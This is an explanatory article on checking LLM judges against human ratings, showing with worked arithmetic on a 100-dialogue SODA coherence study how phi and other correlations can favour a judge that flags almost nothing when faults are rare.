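# Correlation with human ratings as a test of LLM evaluators: how rare faults, small datasets and one-sided errors mislead

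## How is an AI judge checked against human ratings?

Large language models now do much of the grading of other language models' output. An LLM judge, or LLM evaluator, is a language model prompted or trained to rate or label the output of another system. A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot holds a coherent conversation can pay people to read a few hundred dialogues, or have a judge grade each one. Judges cost far less than human readers, and their use has spread quickly. In healthcare alone, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, counted 7 studies that used one in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 46 in the first two months of 2026.

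An AI judge's cheap grades are useful only if they resemble those a careful person would give. Researchers therefore run the judge on items that people have already rated and compare the two sets of ratings. This is called meta-evaluation. They usually summarize the comparison with a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1. Many researchers treat a high value as proof that the judge works, but whether it is depends on the data used to calculate it.

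### What the humans and the judge produce

Human ratings are usually yes/no labels or grades on a scale, and one study often has both. In *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024) had three people mark 100 machine-written dialogues 0 or 1 for fluency, coherence and common sense, and grade overall quality from 1 to 5. They then gave several language models the same guidelines and asked for the same four numbers. Grades can also measure something narrower than overall quality. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) assembled 20 datasets for *LLMs instead of Human Judges*, and in one of them raters graded, from 1 to 5, how plausible it was that the last reply belonged to the dialogue.

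Human raters disagree, so researchers usually merge their ratings into one reference rating per item. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso took the majority vote for the 0/1 labels and the average for overall quality. Merging hides whose opinions the judge had to match, and the correlation depends on who the raters were and how they worked. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two groups, three experts and five crowdworkers, who had rated the same 1,600 machine-written summaries. The judge's average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated above 0.6 with those of the rest of the group, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random.

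An LLM judge can produce a score in several ways. The simplest is to ask it for a number. Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, instead asked open-source models a yes/no question, such as whether a response is relevant to its context. Their score was the probability the model gave to "Yes", divided by the total probability of "Yes" and "No". G-Eval averages 20 separate answers from the same model. Both methods can turn a yes/no question into a fraction, which matters when someone has to decide how low a score counts as a "no".

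### The four cells

When the humans and the judge both give yes/no labels, every item falls into one of four cells, whose names depend on which answer counts as "positive". Here the judge looks for faults, such as incoherence, so a faulty item counts as positive, just as having the disease does in a medical test.

| | Humans: faulty | Humans: sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags it** | Hit | False alarm (false positive) |
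| **Judge passes it** | Miss (false negative) | Correct pass |

In an invented set of ten dialogues, humans call dialogues 1, 2 and 3 incoherent, and the AI judge flags 1, 2, 4 and 5. The judge therefore has 2 hits, 1 miss, 2 false alarms and 5 correct passes. Five rates can be calculated from these counts.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fault share (prevalence) | Faulty items ÷ all items | 3/10 = 0.30 |
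| Flag rate | Flagged items ÷ all items | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| Recall | Hits ÷ faulty items | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| False-alarm rate | False alarms ÷ sound items | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| Precision | Hits ÷ flagged items | 2/4 = 0.50 |

Recall is calculated only from the dialogues that humans rated faulty, and the false-alarm rate only from those they rated sound. Precision depends on both groups, so adding more sound dialogues at the same false-alarm rate would produce more false alarms and lower the precision. Accuracy, the share of the judge's labels that match the human ones, is 7 out of 10 here, the same as for a judge that never flagged anything.

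Papers do not agree on which class is positive, so a reader has to check. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso code a coherent dialogue as 1, which would normally make coherent the positive class, yet they use "false positives" to mean sound dialogues that the judge wrongly flagged. *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges, splits scores from 1 to 5 into two classes, with the good items, those scoring 4 or more, as the positive class. The choice changes some of the rates. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that swapping the classes turns recall into the recall of the other class, but turns precision into a different quantity, the negative predictive value. In the ten dialogues, the same labels from the same judge give a precision of 0.50 when faulty is positive and 5/6, or 0.83, when sound is positive.

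### Four correlations that become one

Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line. For each item, take the distance of the human rating from the human average and the distance of the judge's rating from the judge's average, and multiply the two. Add up the products and divide by a term for the spread of both lists:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

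Here x is the human rating, y is the judge's rating, and the bars mark averages. The result is 1 if all the points lie on a rising line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear relation.

Spearman's correlation, ρ, is Pearson's formula applied to ranks. The lowest rating gets rank 1, the next rank 2, and tied items share the average of their ranks. Only the order of the ratings matters, so Spearman suits scales on which the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 4 to 5. On graded scores, the two coefficients can differ widely. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), a study of simulated patients for medical training, the AI judge's coherence scores on 12 dialogues had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with the average human ratings and a Spearman correlation of 0.45.

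The point-biserial correlation is Pearson's r between yes/no labels and numerical scores, such as human labels of 0 or 1 and a judge's scores from 1 to 100. The phi coefficient is Pearson's r between two sets of yes/no labels. Machine-learning papers often call phi the Matthews correlation coefficient.

Phi has a formula of its own in terms of the four cells, and it follows from Pearson's in a few steps. Write 1 for faulty and 0 for sound. The average of the human labels is then the fault share, p, and the average of the judge's labels is the flag rate, q. The standard deviation of a 0/1 list with average p is √(p(1 − p)). The product of the two labels is 1 for a hit and 0 for everything else, so its average over n items is hits ÷ n. Pearson's formula becomes

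r = (hits/n − p × q) / √( p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) )

Multiplying top and bottom by n² and writing out the counts gives

φ = (hits × correct passes − false alarms × misses) / √( faulty × sound × flagged × passed )

where the four terms under the root are the row and column totals of the table. For the ten dialogues:

φ = (2 × 5 − 2 × 1) / √(3 × 7 × 4 × 6) = 8 / √504 ≈ 0.36

The first version gives the same: (0.2 − 0.3 × 0.4) divided by √(0.21 × 0.24) is again 0.36.

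Spearman's coefficient, which is Pearson's r computed on ranks, is also 0.36. The seven sound dialogues share the average of ranks 1 to 7, which is 4, and the three faulty ones share rank 9. The six dialogues that the judge passed share rank 3.5, and the four it flagged share rank 8.5. Each list of ranks still has only two values, so it is the original list of 0s and 1s stretched and shifted, which leaves Pearson's r unchanged. The two coefficients also match in published data when scores are binary. *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020), a paper that introduced an automatic dialogue metric, reports agreement between human annotators on replies from the Topical-Chat dataset. For whether a reply was understandable, scored 0 or 1, Pearson and Spearman were both 0.5102. For whether it sounded natural, scored from 1 to 3, they were 0.4864 and 0.4871.

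On two yes/no lists, the Spearman, point-biserial and Matthews coefficients all equal phi. Swapping the positive class in both lists leaves phi unchanged, while swapping it in only one changes phi's sign.

Cohen's kappa, the main rival, measures agreement beyond what chance would give:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of items on which the judge and the humans agree. Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each calls an item faulty. In the example, Po is 0.7 and Pe is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, so kappa is (0.7 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. Kappa equals phi when the judge flags as many items as the humans do. When the totals differ, kappa is closer to zero than phi, unless both coefficients are zero.

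### Why dialogue research took up correlation

Researchers were checking automatic metrics against human ratings before LLM judges existed. In the mid-2010s, they often scored a chatbot's reply with measures from machine translation, which compare it with a single reply written by a person. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, compared such scores with human judgments and found a very weak correlation on Twitter conversations and none on technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. A conversation can continue well in many ways, so a good reply may have little in common with the one used for comparison. Newer metrics were then also tested by their correlation with human judgments.

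Two datasets from Carnegie Mellon University set the pattern for these checks in 2020. One was released with the USR metric. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) introduced the other, FED (fine-grained evaluation of dialog), to test automatic metrics by their correlation with human judgment. The dataset covers 124 conversations and eighteen qualities, with five annotators per conversation. The paper's own metric, also called FED, uses the probability that the language model DialoGPT would answer a reply with a remark such as "That is really interesting!" For overall quality, its Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.209 on single replies and 0.443 on whole dialogues.

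The Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC), a series of competitions in which teams work on shared data, then used the coefficient to rank metrics. Its tenth edition ranked them by their average Spearman correlation with human scores, according to *MME-CRS* (2022), a paper on one of the entries. The eleventh also ranked by Spearman correlation. In *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) wrote that they expected any entry to correlate with human judgments and to explain its scores.

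Researchers had good reasons to use correlation. Some people rate generously and others severely, which *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) deals with by standardising the scores. Correlation does something similar to the full list of human scores and the full list of metric scores, because neither list's average or spread affects the result. Researchers could therefore compare a metric that outputs log-probabilities with people who grade from 1 to 5. But for the same reason, a judge could be consistently too harsh or too lenient and still have a correlation of 1, as Han, Titericz and colleagues note in *Judge's Verdict* (2025).

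Mehri and Eskenazi gave another reason for choosing correlation over kappa for their own annotators. A 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1, but ordinary kappa treats both disagreements alike, although weighted kappa does not. Correlation also needs no threshold. To report accuracy on fluency, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso had to choose a cut-off, and they counted a dialogue as fluent if the judge scored it above 50 on a scale from 1 to 100. For coherence, they could compute a point-biserial correlation from the raw scores without a cut-off, but this does not show how the judge would perform with one.

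### The check in 2025 and 2026

Correlation is still a standard check. The twelfth DSTC kept Spearman correlation as the criterion for grading whole dialogues on ten qualities (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*). The best system, a plain prompt to the small model Llama-3-8B, had an average correlation of 0.1681. The average uses absolute correlations because the organisers suspected that some teams had scored certain qualities backwards, so a judge could also earn credit for ranking dialogues in the wrong order. For a separate task with two labels, safe and unsafe, the organisers used ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen item of one class scores higher than a randomly chosen item of the other.

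Other researchers combine measures or do without correlation. Bavaresco and colleagues use Spearman for grades and kappa for categories, but concede that correlation with human judges may not be the best test, since people and models can share biases. Han and colleagues use correlation as a first filter, which 36 of their 54 judges passed by reaching 0.80. Of those, 27 also passed a second test based on kappa. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding assistants that converse with a user, reports a weighted kappa of 0.51 for its coherence judge on 360 dialogues. It also reports how often the judge ranks two systems in the same order as the humans. Collot and colleagues reject both correlation and kappa for choosing a judge, and favour balanced accuracy, which uses only recall and the false-alarm rate.

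New dialogue benchmarks often justify their AI judge with a correlation computed on a few dozen items. *SocialPersona* (2026) tests GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-Max as judges on 30 responses, and prefers Spearman correlation because it does not assume that the steps on a scale from 0 to 5 are equal. *T1-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents, has human ratings for 60 conversations. Its judge reaches a Spearman correlation of 0.457 for coherence and 0.525 for helpfulness, and the paper takes these values as support for replacing human raters with the judge at scale. But a correlation of 0.457 does not measure how many of the incoherent conversations the judge caught.

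## How did a judge that found one incoherent dialogue in twelve outscore one that found two?

In April 2024, two OpenAI models graded the same 100 short dialogues for coherence. Human annotators had labelled 12 of them incoherent. GPT-4 found two of the 12 and GPT-3.5 found one, yet GPT-3.5's grades correlated more strongly with the human labels (0.27 against 0.17). Mendonça and colleagues presented the result that August at a workshop on conversational AI in Bangkok.

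OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 2026 shutdown dates for both judges, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 and gpt-4-1106-preview, and current models are far stronger. The experiment is still useful because its numbers are small enough to check by hand and the correlation works the same way for any judge.

### Where the dialogues came from

Mendonça and colleagues set out to show that the usual test data for dialogue judges was outdated. Most of it contained replies from old, weak chatbots, whose faults are easy to spot. They wanted dialogues by a modern language model, so they took some from SODA, a dataset of about 1.5 million conversations written by GPT-3.5.

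In *SODA*, Kim, Hessel and colleagues (2022) started each conversation from a fact in a database of everyday knowledge, for example that a person has to take a first step before moving closer to a goal. A template turned the fact into sentences about a named person. GPT-3.5 expanded these into a story of two or three sentences, and then wrote a conversation between two people in the story. In this example, a woman called Madeleine talks to her coach about her training.

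The researchers then discarded almost a third of the conversations, including those with repetitive patterns, more than two speakers or dangerous content. People compared 300 dialogues sampled from SODA with 300 from DailyDialog, a widely used human-written dataset, and preferred SODA on all six criteria. SODA was therefore likely to contain few faults.

Mendonça and colleagues used the first 100 dialogues of SODA's test set, without selecting for faults. By majority vote, the annotators called 88 of them coherent and all 100 fluent. The same researchers got similar results in a follow-up, *SODA-EVAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2024), where they listed each problem they found in 100 dialogues from the test set, possibly the same ones. Coherence problems appeared in 14% and lapses of common sense in 12%. The only language error was a minor typo, and 71% of the dialogues had no problems.

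### Who decided what was incoherent

The three annotators worked in the authors' research lab, and two of them co-wrote the paper. The guidelines defined a coherent dialogue as one that does not contradict itself. To measure agreement, Mendonça and colleagues correlated each annotator's ratings with the average of all three. The result was 0.70 for coherence, 0.65 for common sense and 0.74 for overall quality, which they describe as high.

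Those values overstate the agreement, because each annotator's own rating makes up a third of the average. Even if the three people's ratings were unrelated, each person's would have a Pearson correlation of about 0.58 with the average (own calculation: 1/√3, if all three vary equally). The published values are Spearman correlations, so the comparison is only rough. The twelve dialogues count as incoherent because most of the three colleagues judged them so, and another three people might have picked a somewhat different twelve.

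In one of the twelve incoherent dialogues, a speaker plans to move back to their home country to be near ageing relatives. Their partner asks what will happen to the two of them. The speaker answers that "it's not like we're moving to different countries" and that both will stay in the same region, then suggests that the partner visit them in their home country. The annotators rated the dialogue fluent but incoherent and lacking in common sense, and gave it 2 out of 5 overall. GPT-4 judged it fluent, coherent and sensible, and gave it 5.

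GPT-4's prompt had even illustrated incoherence with this kind of mistake, using the example of someone who says they are flying to London for the first time and later mentions an earlier visit. Mendonça and colleagues suggest that coherence is harder to judge than common sense because a reader can often spot a silly action in a single line, but has to compare two lines, which may be far apart, to notice a contradiction.

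### Eight judges, three prompts

The experiment tested eight combinations of model and prompt. The plain prompt repeated the annotators' guidelines, so a model had to rate coherence as 0 or 1. Four models received it: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.

The two GPT models also ran with two prompting methods from earlier work. *LLM-EVAL* (Lin and Chen, 2023) requests scores for every quality in a single call, and in this experiment the scale went up to 100. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) has the model write its own evaluation steps before scoring. *G-EVAL* also reports that models score in whole numbers and often repeat the same one, which leaves many items tied. Averaging over repeated answers breaks some of the ties.

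Mendonça and colleagues reported these results:

| Judge | Fluency (accuracy) | Coherence (point-biserial) | Common sense (point-biserial) | Overall quality (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-EVAL, GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 0.2283 | 0.0425 | 0.2716 |
| G-EVAL, GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.1749 | 0.4348 | 0.3789 |
| LLM-EVAL, GPT-3.5 | 1.00 | 0.1834 | 0.1993 | 0.2435 |
| LLM-EVAL, GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.2489 | 0.4054 | 0.3811 |
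| Plain prompt, GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 0.2721 | 0.3353 | 0.1857 |
| Plain prompt, GPT-4 | 0.99 | 0.1659 | 0.3440 | 0.3782 |
| Plain prompt, Llama-3-8B | 0.99 | 0.1155 | 0.0205 | 0.1953 |
| Plain prompt, Llama-3-70B | 0.99 | 0.2722 | 0.0205 | 0.2115 |

No judge did well on coherence, but their ranking is still odd. With the plain prompt, GPT-3.5 came second of eight on coherence and last on overall quality, while GPT-4 came seventh on coherence and third on overall quality. Mendonça and colleagues write in their discussion that the larger models consistently did better on both coherence and common sense, but in their own results GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on coherence with two of the three prompts.

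A comparison with dialogue length shows how weak these correlations are. The authors checked whether longer dialogues had more faults, and found a correlation of −0.228 between length and coherence. A judge that ignored the words and preferred shorter dialogues would therefore have scored 0.228, ahead of four of the eight judges, including GPT-4 with the plain prompt. It would also have beaten four of the eight on overall quality, where the correlation with length was −0.251. The authors caution that the sample contained few long dialogues.

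### Rebuilding the two tables

With the plain prompt, both the judge and the humans gave yes/no answers on coherence, so the point-biserial correlation is the phi coefficient and depends only on the four counts in the two-by-two table of their answers. Mendonça and colleagues report enough to fill in that table. The humans called 12 of the 100 dialogues incoherent. GPT-3.5 flagged only one dialogue, which was among those 12, while GPT-4 flagged six, of which two were. The remaining counts follow by subtraction (own calculation).

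| GPT-3.5 | Humans: incoherent | Humans: coherent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Passed** | 11 | 88 | 99 |
| **Total** | 12 | 88 | 100 |

| GPT-4 | Humans: incoherent | Humans: coherent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Passed** | 10 | 84 | 94 |
| **Total** | 12 | 88 | 100 |

For GPT-3.5, the phi formula gives (own calculation):

φ = (1 × 88 − 0 × 11) / √(12 × 88 × 1 × 99) = 88 / √104,544 ≈ 88 / 323.3 ≈ 0.272

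For GPT-4 (own calculation):

φ = (2 × 84 − 4 × 10) / √(12 × 88 × 6 × 94) = 128 / √595,584 ≈ 128 / 771.7 ≈ 0.166

The published values are 0.2721 and 0.1659, so the rebuilt tables fit.

GPT-4 has the larger numerator, 128 against 88, but scores lower because its denominator is more than twice as large. Both denominators use the same counts of 12 incoherent and 88 coherent dialogues, so they differ only in the number of flagged dialogues multiplied by the number not flagged, which is 1 × 99 for GPT-3.5 and 6 × 94 for GPT-4.

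### What the false alarms explain

Mendonça and colleagues attributed the reversal to GPT-3.5's fewer false positives, and the arithmetic supports them. If GPT-4 had found the same two incoherent dialogues with no false positives, it would have scored 0.387. One false positive would have lowered that to 0.296, still above GPT-3.5, and a second to 0.239, below GPT-3.5 (own calculation). Finding one more incoherent dialogue therefore made up for one false positive but not for two, and GPT-4 had four.

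Their explanation leaves out that GPT-3.5 avoided false alarms by flagging almost nothing. It passed 99 dialogues out of 100, including 11 of the 12 that the humans had called incoherent. GPT-4 missed 10 of the 12. Neither would be much use for finding incoherent dialogues, and a developer who chose between them by correlation would pick the one that found fewer. The authors do not recommend GPT-3.5, and they interpret both the low correlations and the low counts as signs that the judges struggled.

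GPT-3.5's score also depends on a single answer. If it had flagged one of the 88 coherent dialogues instead, its correlation would have been −0.04 (own calculation). If it had flagged nothing, its correlation would have been undefined, because the formula would divide by zero. The models answered once per dialogue, at a setting that allows some randomness, so another run could have changed that answer.

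A count of false alarms also doesn't show what caused them. In one dialogue, a speaker asks for advice on patenting a catalytic converter they have invented. A judge marked the dialogue down and, when asked why, gave the reason that the catalytic converter is not a new invention. This is true, but the annotators had not taken specialist knowledge into account, so Mendonça and colleagues counted the judge's verdict as an error. For *SODA-EVAL*, the same researchers had GPT-4 list problems in thousands of SODA dialogues, and it often reported that a speaker's name did not match their pronouns. Kim and colleagues had replaced the original names at random to make them more diverse, without changing the pronouns. Some of GPT-4's four false alarms on coherence may have had a similar cause, but the published counts don't show whether they did.

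### The best score may also come from a single flag

Llama-3-70B has the highest published coherence score, 0.2722. A judge that flags one incoherent dialogue and nothing else, as GPT-3.5 did, gets a phi of 0.27217, which rounds to the same value. Llama-3-70B may therefore also have found only one of the twelve incoherent dialogues.

This is an inference, since Mendonça and colleagues give no counts for the Llama models. Going through every possible combination of hits and false alarms turns up two others that also round to 0.2722 (own calculation):

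| Hits (of 12) | False alarms (of 88) | Phi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.27217 |
| 7 | 19 | 0.27221 |
| 11 | 44 | 0.27217 |

The published scores of Llama-3-70B and GPT-3.5 differ by 0.0001, which is a small reason to doubt that the two had the same counts. However, GPT-3.5's score of 0.2721 looks like a rounding error, because its known counts give 0.2722.

Two other clues suggest that the judge flagged only one dialogue. The authors cite its 0.2722 as evidence that judges struggle to identify incoherent dialogues, which would be strange if it had found 11 of the 12. The smaller Llama-3-8B also seems to have flagged very few dialogues, since the only combination that gives its published 0.1155 is one hit and two false alarms (own calculation).

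Whichever row is correct, the table shows how little the coefficient reveals about a judge. A judge that misses 11 of 12 incoherent dialogues and never flags a coherent one has exactly the same correlation as a judge that misses one and wrongly flags half of the coherent dialogues. Someone screening dialogues before release might want the second judge, and someone who has to justify every flag might want the first.

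### Why fluency has no correlation

The annotators found no dialogue that lacked fluency, so the human labels did not vary. In the formula, the fault share p is 0 and there are no hits, so the top is 0 − 0 × q = 0. The bottom contains √(p(1 − p)), which is also 0. The correlation is therefore undefined, however good or bad the judge is. The annotators' agreement with one another was undefined for the same reason, even though they agreed on every dialogue.

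Mendonça and colleagues therefore used accuracy for fluency, and every judge scored at least 0.97. All 100 dialogues were fluent, so every error was a false alarm. The worst judge, G-EVAL with GPT-4, raised three, five judges raised one, and the two LLM-EVAL judges raised none. But a program that printed "fluent" 100 times would also have scored 1.00. They write in the introduction that dialogues lacking fluency are "both easy to detect, and hard to find". The experiment supports the claim that they are hard to find, but it can't show that they are easy to detect because the dataset contained none.

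LLM-EVAL's perfect accuracy also depended partly on the cut-off. One dialogue is grammatical but contains a hallucination that makes it hard to follow. LLM-EVAL scored it much lower than the others but still above 50, so it counted as "fluent". The authors credit the finer scale for this success. With a higher cut-off, the same score could have wrongly marked the dialogue as not fluent.

### Limits of the experiment

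Mendonça and colleagues meant their 100 dialogues to illustrate what existing benchmarks miss, not to serve as a new benchmark, and they list several reasons for caution. All the dialogues are in English, and the annotators share a Western background and a profession. One model wrote both sides of every conversation, so no human reacted to a confusing reply as a real user might. They also warn that models may miss their own errors, which could matter here because an earlier GPT-3.5 model wrote the dialogues that GPT-3.5 judged.

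They acknowledge that asking a judge which of two responses is better would mostly avoid the problems they describe. They chose to study single ratings because these give more information about each response, particularly when the compared systems are close in quality.

They also compare LLM-EVAL's best correlation for overall quality, 0.38, with the 0.71 that the method had reached on the older FED dialogues. The drop cannot be attributed to harder dialogues alone, because the model changed too. Lin and Chen obtained the 0.71 with Anthropic's Claude v1.3, whereas the 0.38 came from GPT-4.

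For their next benchmark, described in *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025) generated more than 38,000 dialogues in six languages and had GPT-4.1 label the problems in them. They then chose 600 for human annotation, aiming for an even spread of problem types and of overall scores, rather than relying on whatever faults the first 100 dialogues happened to contain. The newer judges they tested on these dialogues, including reasoning models, still could not reliably detect a lack of empathy or common sense.

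## How do false alarms, misses and the share of faulty dialogues set the correlation?

GPT-4 found more incoherent dialogues than GPT-3.5 did but had a lower correlation. The correlation, phi, depends both on how well a judge tells incoherent dialogues from coherent ones and on how many dialogues it flags. A few lines of algebra can separate these two effects for any judge that gives yes/no labels.

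*The Dutch Draw* (2022), a paper on baselines for yes/no predictions, notes that the coefficient Matthews published in 1975 is identical to the phi coefficient, which the statistician Udny Yule introduced in 1912.

### Splitting phi into its parts

Youden's J is the judge's recall, R, minus its false-alarm rate, F. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that flags faulty and sound dialogues at the same rate has a J of 0.

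Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, explain J with three students who copy 25%, 50% and 75% of the answers on a yes/no exam and guess the rest. Each student's J equals the share copied, regardless of how many correct answers are "yes" or how often the student guesses "yes".

Collot and colleagues show that when a judge compares two chatbots, it shrinks the true difference between them, multiplying it by J. If 12% of one chatbot's dialogues are incoherent and 6% of the other's, a judge with a J of 0.7 will on average report a gap of 4.2 percentage points instead of 6.

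To get from J to phi, start with the flag rate. Faulty dialogues make up a share p of the dataset, and the judge flags R of them. It also flags F of the rest, so

q = pR + (1 − p)F

Hits make up a share pR of all items. The top of the formula for phi, hits/n − pq, therefore becomes

pR − p × [pR + (1 − p)F] = p(1 − p)(R − F) = p(1 − p)J

Dividing by √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)) gives

φ = J × √(p(1 − p)) / √(q(1 − q))

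Chicco and colleagues derive the same equation, as does Ferrer (2022) in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*. *Factoring a 2 x 2 contingency table* gives a version from genetics, where researchers use phi to measure how often two DNA markers occur together. It splits phi into a difference of two rates and a factor that depends only on the row and column totals.

√(p(1 − p)) is the standard deviation of the human labels. It is the same for every judge tested on the same dialogues, so it doesn't affect their ranking. √(q(1 − q)) is the standard deviation of the judge's labels. It is largest, at 0.5, when the judge flags half of the dialogues, and falls towards 0 as the judge flags almost none or almost all of them. Because this term is in the denominator, a judge that flags very few dialogues gets a higher phi than one that flags about half, for the same J.

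The two judges from the SODA experiment, with 12 incoherent dialogues out of 100, differ in both J and flag rate (own calculation):

| Judge | J | Spread of human labels | Spread of judge's labels | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.083 | 0.325 | 0.099 | 0.272 |
| GPT-4 | 0.121 | 0.325 | 0.237 | 0.166 |

GPT-4's J is almost 1.5 times GPT-3.5's, but GPT-3.5 has the higher correlation because the ratio of the two spreads multiplies its J by 3.27 and GPT-4's by 1.37. At a flag rate of 1%, GPT-3.5 needed only 42% of GPT-4's J to match GPT-4's correlation.

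A student in the exam could use the same effect. Suppose 12 of 100 correct answers are "yes" and the student copies half of the 100. If the student guesses "yes" on half of the others, phi will be about 0.35. If the student guesses "yes" on only one in fifty of them, phi will be about 0.64 (own calculation). J is 0.5 in both cases because the student copies the same number of answers.

### Is the extra credit for rare flags deserved?

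Ferrer thinks not, because how often a system makes a certain decision is neither good nor bad in itself. One of Ferrer's examples has 1,000 items, 100 of them from the rarer class, and three systems that all have a J of 0.5:

| Rare items missed (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Phi |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 25 | 225 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 450 | 0.30 |

The effect also appears when the classes are equally common. With 500 items in each class and a J of 0.1, phi is 0.10 for a system that errs equally on both classes and 0.23 for one that makes all its errors on a single class, whichever class that is.

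Chicco and colleagues defend phi and show that, apart from its sign, it is the geometric mean of J and markedness, which measures how far a user can trust the judge's answers. Markedness is the precision, plus the share of passed items that are sound, minus 1. GPT-3.5's only flag was correct and 88 of the 99 dialogues it passed were coherent, so its markedness is 1 + 0.89 − 1 = 0.89. GPT-4's is 0.33 + 0.89 − 1 = 0.23, since only two of its six flags were correct (own calculation). By this reading, GPT-3.5 has the higher phi because its flags were more trustworthy, although that rests on a single flag.

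J measures how well a judge separates faulty dialogues from sound ones. Someone who will act on each answer also needs to know how often the answers are right. Phi combines the two, so a good result on one can offset a poor result on the other.

The classifier with the highest J can also differ from the one with the highest phi on real data. Chicco and colleagues tested four classifiers on gene measurements from 62 people, 40 of whom had colon cancer. Naïve Bayes had the highest J (0.444) but the lowest phi (0.408). A decision tree had the highest phi (0.447) and the second-highest J (0.429). These gaps are small, and so is the dataset.

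### A judge with no false alarms

The extra credit is easiest to calculate for a judge that never flags a sound dialogue. Its false-alarm rate is 0, so J equals the recall and the flag rate is pR. The formula becomes

φ = R × √(p(1 − p)) / √(pR(1 − pR)) = √( R(1 − p) / (1 − pR) )

When faults are rare and the judge makes no false alarms, 1 − p and 1 − pR are both close to 1, so phi is close to the square root of recall. Phi is therefore higher than recall, and the difference matters most for weak judges. A judge that finds 1% of the faults has a phi of about 0.1, and one that finds a quarter of them has a phi of about 0.5.

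With 12 faulty dialogues out of 100, the values are as follows (own calculation):

| Faulty dialogues found | Recall | Phi | Square root of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 12 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 3 of 12 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 6 of 12 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 9 of 12 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The psychologist Jacob Cohen classed a correlation of 0.5 as large. On this dataset, a judge with no false alarms reaches 0.5 at a recall of 0.27, which means it misses almost three quarters of the incoherent dialogues.

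Chicco and colleagues describe a nearly identical case in a much larger invented dataset, where only 11 of 90,011 items belong to the rare class. The classifier recognises one of the 11 and makes no mistakes on the other 90,000. Its J is 0.091 and its phi is 0.301, almost exactly the square root of J. They conclude that a middling phi does not mean the same as a middling J. Their example also shows that rare faults and one-sided errors are enough to produce the square-root effect, even in a large dataset.

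### A judge with no misses

Now take a judge that finds every faulty dialogue but also flags some sound ones. Its recall is 1, so J is 1 − F. It passes only sound dialogues, which make up a share (1 − p)(1 − F) of the dataset, and its precision is p/q. Putting these into the formula gives

φ = (1 − F) × √( p(1 − p) / (q × (1 − p)(1 − F)) ) = √( precision × (1 − F) )

When faults are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than hits, which lowers precision. Phi can therefore be low even with perfect recall.

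Two invented judges show how different the errors behind one correlation can be. Both grade 100 dialogues, of which 12 are faulty. A cautious judge flags three dialogues, all of them faulty. A sweeping judge flags 38, including all 12 faulty ones and 26 sound ones. Their results are (own calculation):

| | Cautious judge | Sweeping judge |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty dialogues found | 3 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
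| False alarms | 0 of 88 | 26 of 88 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Accuracy | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| J | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Phi | 0.476 | 0.472 |

Phi is nearly the same for the two judges. It is √(0.25 × 0.88 / 0.97) ≈ 0.476 for the cautious judge and √(0.316 × 0.705) ≈ 0.472 for the sweeping judge.

If people read every flagged dialogue before a chatbot's release, they will read 38 dialogues with the sweeping judge and see all 12 faulty ones, but with the cautious judge they will miss nine of the 12. If a developer instead deletes flagged dialogues from a training set without reading them, using the sweeping judge will remove 26 good dialogues, while using the cautious judge will remove none.

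### How many false alarms cancel out one more find?

J weights misses and false alarms in a fixed ratio. With 12 faulty and 88 sound dialogues, catching one more faulty dialogue raises J by 1/12, and one more false alarm lowers it by 1/88. Catching one more faulty dialogue therefore offsets 88/12, or about seven, false alarms.

With phi, the number of false alarms that one extra hit can offset depends on what the judge has already flagged. One extra hit would have offset only one extra false alarm for GPT-3.5, but three for GPT-4. For a judge that starts with 8 hits and 20 false alarms, it would offset five (own calculation). False alarms therefore lower phi most for a judge that flags very little, and such a judge can avoid that drop by continuing to flag very little.

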